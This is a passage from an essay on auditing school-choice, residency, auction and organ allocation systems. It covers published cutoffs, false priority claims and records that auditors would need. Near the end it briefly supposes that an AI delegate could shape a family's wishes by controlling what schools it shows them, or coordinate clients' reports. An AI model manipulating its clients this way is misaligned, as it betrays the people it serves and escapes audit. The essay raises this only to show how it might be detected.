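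An authority might also publish false cutoffs. If the city uses top trading cycles and claims that the cutoff at X was first place, c will be satisfied. But b, who is third at X and has a seat there, can see that the figure is false. Möller counts this as detection, and proves that students who see only their own scores, their own assigned places and the cutoffs can together detect any unstable matching. In practice, b has just got their first choice, so they have little reason to report the false cutoff.

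### The residency match in 1995

More than one stable matching can respect every priority, so a matching that passes this check may still be the wrong one. Suppose doctor 1 prefers hospital A and doctor 2 prefers hospital B, while A would rather have doctor 2 and B would rather have doctor 1. If the doctors propose, both get their first choice. If the hospitals propose, both doctors get their second choice. No one has a justified complaint in either case.

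This was the problem with the American residency match, which until 1998 used a procedure that worked roughly as if the hospitals proposed. In 1995 critics claimed that the programme had broken its promise to use a mechanism that residents couldn't manipulate. Möller reports that Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson later confirmed the claim independently. By Möller's theorem, no resident could have proved it from their own result, even knowing exactly how the hospitals ranked people, so confirming it took outsiders who could examine the algorithm.

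### How many people have to compare notes

The two doctors could have discovered the problem by showing each other their lists. *Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) uses this idea to measure how many applicants must pool their information to expose any departure from the announced rule. Two are always enough under immediate acceptance and serial dictatorship, but under deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, some departures stay hidden unless every applicant takes part.

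Under immediate acceptance, an applicant who was wrongly denied a seat and the person who got it can detect the error between them. Without seeing anyone else's list, they can compare how high each ranked the school and, if they ranked it equally, who had priority.

Grigoryan and Möller's proof for deferred acceptance fits the three-student example if c's true first choice is changed to Z. Everyone should then get their first choice, with a at Y and b at X, but the city instead puts a at X and b at Y. When a and b compare lists, they find that each wanted the other's school, but this doesn't prove that the city departed from deferred acceptance. If c had ranked X first, c's application there would have moved b to Y and a to X before being rejected. Only c's list can settle the question, and c is happy at Z and has no reason to complain. In a large city, any of the other applicants might have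 made such an application.

Under deferred acceptance, a family can therefore check from a single cutoff whether a child with lower priority took the seat it wanted, but it may need everybody's list to check whether the city ran the announced procedure. The first check matters more to most families. Needing everybody's list is the worst case, and many departures from the procedure would be easier to expose.

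Schools can also break the rules without changing the algorithm. Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, quote a report by the inspector general of Chicago's school board, who audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–17 and found that nearly 6,900 failed. Some of the failures may have been missing paperwork, and many principals didn't know all the rules. Other principals screened out applicants with poor attendance or favoured the children of district employees, and one admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. An outside auditor with the schools' files could find these violations, but a rejected applicant would have struggled to.

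### Telling applicants more

*Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions* (2026), by Rustamdjan Hakimov and Madhav Raghavan, separates a student's doubt about whether the authority worked out their match correctly from the doubt about whether the authority used the promised procedure at all. The paper shows that the first doubt can be settled either by publishing cutoffs or by using a procedure that asks students for one school at a time and gives them enough feedback along the way. Settling the second doubt takes both.

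The theory assumes that students can reason correctly from this feedback. Hakimov and Raghavan therefore tested whether subjects could use it to verify their own matches, in a laboratory experiment with several versions of deferred acceptance. The results strongly supported both remedies. Parents may not do as well, since Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) caution that findings from school-choice laboratories may not carry over to real families. Answering questions in every round also takes time, though a delegate that already knew the family's ranking could do it.

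### Auctioneers who can't be caught

Auctions have the same problem, but the auctioneer's motive is usually obvious. A bidder who bids $100 in a sealed second-price auction and is charged $99 can't tell whether a rival really bid $99. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) describes a Connecticut auctioneer who received high postal bids from an elderly customer who trusted him. He charged the man his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

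Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any deviation that no single bidder would detect. They prove that no auction that maximises expected revenue and charges only the winner can be sealed, strategyproof and credible at once. The first-price auction is sealed and credible, because winners know they should pay what they bid, but it isn't strategyproof. The second-price auction is sealed and strategyproof but not credible. The ascending clock auction is strategyproof and credible but takes many rounds.

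The clock auction is credible because the auctioneer doesn't know how much further the last bidder would go. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the minimum price is 5, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 7. The auctioneer can sell at 7 or pretend that the rival is still bidding. The remaining bidder's value is between 7 and 10, so pushing the price to 8 carries a one-in-three risk of losing the sale and lowers expected revenue from 7 to 5.33. In the sealed auction, the auctioneer has already read the winner's bid and can overstate the rival's bid without risking the sale.

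Clock auctions are too slow for advertising slots that sell in milliseconds. According to a 2017 trade report quoted by Akbarpour and Li, some online auctioneers raised the minimum price after seeing the bids, and buyers and publishers could catch them only by comparing data. An agency that bids for both the winner and the runner-up can make that comparison by itself, but it is also best placed to hold down the runner-up's bid.

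### Boston's walk zones

Sometimes an authority follows its rule exactly, but the rule doesn't do what people think it does. Boston used to give children who lived near a school priority at half of its seats. The district's explanation, quoted in *Minimalist Market Design*, said the remaining seats were open to children from outside the zone but didn't specify which half the computer should fill first.

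Suppose a school has ten seats and twenty applicants, ten from its walk zone and ten from outside. The walk-zone children have the odd lottery numbers and the others the even ones.

| Rule | Walk-zone children admitted | Other children admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 5 | 5 |
| Five reserved seats, filled first | 5 | 5 |
| Five reserved seats, filled last | 8 | 2 |
| Walk-zone priority at every seat | 10 | 0 |

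If the reserved seats are filled first, they go to the walk-zone children with numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, who would mostly have got in anyway. The remaining walk-zone children have poor numbers, so outsiders take all the open seats and the reserve has no effect. If the open seats are filled first, they go to children 1 to 5, and the reserved seats then go to five more walk-zone children.

Between 2005 and 2013 Boston's system worked much like the second row. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) show in *Reserve Design* that filling the reserved seats later has the same kind of effect as reserving more of them. Their earlier working paper, *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (2013), finds that reversing the order in which seats are filled moves the outcome almost three-quarters of the way from no neighbourhood priority to priority at every seat. When the city understood this, it dropped the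 priority altogether in 2013.

The cutoff check couldn't have exposed the problem. In the second row the reserved seats close at number 9 and the open seats at number 10, so a neighbour with number 11 misses both cutoffs. A count of admitted pupils would also have seemed to confirm the policy, since neighbours got half of the seats.

Publishing the type of seat each child received would have helped. The walk-zone child with lottery number 1 gets a reserved seat if reserved seats are filled first and an open seat if they are filled last. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in centralized school admissions*, study rules that let students verify both their school and their seat type from their own score and the cutoffs. Among strategyproof mechanisms that process all seats together, essentially only two versions of deferred acceptance allow this. Hu and Zhang recommend the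 version that gives a reserved seat only to a student who couldn't win an open one.

Hu and Zhang draw mainly on Chinese high schools, which typically reserve half or more of their seats for particular middle schools. In Shenzhen in 2025, a family reportedly discovered that a reserved seat they believed was their daughter's had gone to an ineligible student from the same school. Hu and Zhang assume the published cutoffs are true, so their rules would not by themselves reveal a false claim of eligibility.

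Many people find reserves hard to understand even when the rules are public. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez offered 1,013 Americans pairs of reserve systems and paid them to pick the one that gave them the better chance of admission. Misunderstanding was widespread, which could lead people to support systems that don't serve them well. Software could avoid the error by simulating both systems, as the table does.

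### Organs that skip the list

In the United States, a computer ranks the possible recipients of each organ from a deceased donor, a process transplant staff call the match run. The regional organisation that recovers the organ must offer it to patients in that order. An allocation is out of sequence if it departs from the order in a way the policy doesn't allow.

In 2024, US organ procurement organisations skipped waiting patients in 19% of transplants from deceased donors, about six times the rate of a few years earlier, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. The government's dashboard put the share at 15.2% of organ allocations in June 2025. Many of the cases involve kidneys. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys were allocated out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times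 as many as in 2020.

The median position at which organisations abandoned the list fell from 393rd to 28th, so they increasingly gave up long before they could have known that a kidney was hard to place. This casts doubt on the usual defence for abandoning the list early, which is that a kidney deteriorates while staff work through refusals and that a quick placement may save it.

The official rules on skipping patients allow less than many people in the field assumed. According to *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page by the national transplant network (OPTN), a federal provision on wastage lets a transplant centre give an organ to another suitable patient if it would otherwise go to waste, but doesn't let the recovery organisation make offers out of order. The network adds that unused organs have increased along with skipping. That is weak evidence that skipping doesn't save organs,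 because a growing supply of hard-to-place organs could cause both.

Patients can't use a cutoff check here, because those the organisation skips may never learn that the organ existed. The network can, because staff must enter a code for every patient they bypass, but its audit then depends on the staff who did the skipping. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation*, a preprint on transplants from 2021 to 2023, found that unusual codes led the official count to miss some cases. The network planned to require a documented reason whenever staff entered "Other".

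In January 2026 the OPTN board was still discussing routine audits as one of several concepts, according to its meeting summary (OPTN, 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to one rule for all organs, arguing in a letter that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had largely resolved itself and that officials appeared to have overridden the unanimous advice of the network's lung committee.

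### False claims

A match can honour every recorded priority even when the records are false. Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) collect recent cases in *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*. English authorities have withdrawn school offers from families who gave false addresses. In Ahmedabad, officials cancelled admissions under a scheme for poor families after finding false income claims, which left vacancies to fill.

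The cheapest audit, which would check only the families who won a seat with a claim, can miss lies that harm other students, as the three-student example shows. Suppose c outranks b at X only because of a false address. With the correct order, b gets X, a gets Y and c gets Z. With the false order, c displaces b from X, b displaces a from Y, and a displaces c from X. Student c still ends up at Z, with no claim there for an auditor to check, but a and b have lost their first choices because of the lie.

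Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so Bansal and colleagues have the school check a claim, each time it decides whom to keep, only if the result could change that decision. Say a school has two seats and would normally rank students 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Student 1 claims a small priority and student 3 a large one. Student 1 gets in whether or not either claim is true, so the school needs to check only student 3's claim.

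This method provably gives the same match as checking every claim. In simulations, it needed about one check per student, 76% fewer than full checking. A false claim never helps, so reporting both preferences and priorities honestly is always a best strategy.

These results assume that the checks are perfect and that anyone whose claim fails loses all special priority. The second assumption is harsh on honest mistakes. A student who is entitled to the higher of two priorities but claims the lower one gets neither, so a family could lose its entitlement because its delegate ticked the wrong box. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that actual systems may let the family keep the priority it is entitled to.

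Checking documents also can't stop people from changing the facts the documents record. In Vienna, some families register temporarily at an address around the time of school enrolment. The register would confirm the address even if the family never lived there. In transplantation, the hospital supplies the medical facts that determine its own patient's rank, and an auditor would need a clinician to tell an urgent case from an exaggerated one.

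### Whether it can pay to look worse

People usually exaggerate their standing, but occasionally someone gains by lowering it. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) proves that applicants who propose under deferred acceptance never gain this way. A delegate proposing for a family therefore has no strategic reason to leave out a sibling or an address that counts in the family's favour.

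The side that receives proposals can gain by influencing the other side's preferences. In the example with two doctors, hospital A wants doctor 2 but gets doctor 1. Suppose A makes a bad impression on doctor 1 at the interview, so that doctor 1 ranks B first. Both doctors then propose to B, which keeps doctor 1, and doctor 2 goes to A. A gets the doctor it wanted without misreporting its own preferences. Bailey offers no evidence that residency programmes do this on purpose, though applicants say that the interview day affects their rankings.

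A school that wanted to avoid certain pupils could do something similar with the information those pupils' delegates read. The delegates would then submit honest lists based on misleading information, and neither the lists nor the cutoffs would look wrong.

### What AI delegates change

A delegate holds its client's list and priorities, so it could run the cutoff check as soon as the results came out. A company with thousands of clients could also pool their information. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) tried pooling with New York's school lottery. Under immediate acceptance, a company would often have the two people needed to check the city's procedure. Under deferred acceptance, even thousands might not be enough to prove that the city had run the right procedure. The pooled lists would also let the company coordinate its clients' reports.

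A delegate that submits the wrong list is a harder problem. In the first section's example, a's delegate left X off the list because it wrongly believed that a disliked the school, and a ended up at Z. An audit against the submitted lists would find nothing wrong, as with a joint misreport. But a can find the problem by checking the cutoffs against a's true preferences, because a ranks first at X and the cutoff there was second place.

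This works only if the check starts from a's own wishes. If a asks the same delegate to run it, the delegate will use its mistaken belief about X and report no problem, so a family should run the check itself or use a different program.

Even then, a would know only that something had gone wrong, not whether the school had broken its rule or the list had omitted X. The authority could settle that by showing the submitted list to a. If a then blames the delegate, an auditor needs evidence of what a wanted before the results came out, since anyone who missed out on a good school may later claim to have always preferred it.

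| Record | Who would keep it | What it would help an auditor find |
|---|---|---|
| The client's wishes in their own words, dated before the deadline | delegate and client | a list that doesn't match them |
| The submitted list, the client's confirmation and the reason for any departure from the wishes | authority and client | whether an odd entry was a mistake or a choice |
| The delegate's software version, its instructions and any payments from schools or sellers | delegate's company | steering, together with tests of the delegate's loyalty |
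| The company's other clients in the same match | delegate's company, open to the auditor only | joint misreports |
| Every priority claim, the evidence for it and who filed it | authority | false claims, including those of people who later lost the seat |
| Cutoffs and seat types, the order of filling seats and each applicant's own score | authority, which publishes all but the scores | broken priorities and ineffective reserves |
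| Everyone whom staff skipped, with the reason | authority | places given out of order |

Most of these records would contain private information about children or patients, so the auditor would need a legal right to see them and a duty to keep them confidential. Families could check the first two themselves.

A dated record of the client's wishes still cannot show whether the delegate shaped them. A family that learned about schools only from its delegate may sincerely want what the delegate chose to show it, and its wishes, its list and its result will then agree. To detect this, an auditor would also need to know which schools the delegate considered and left out.
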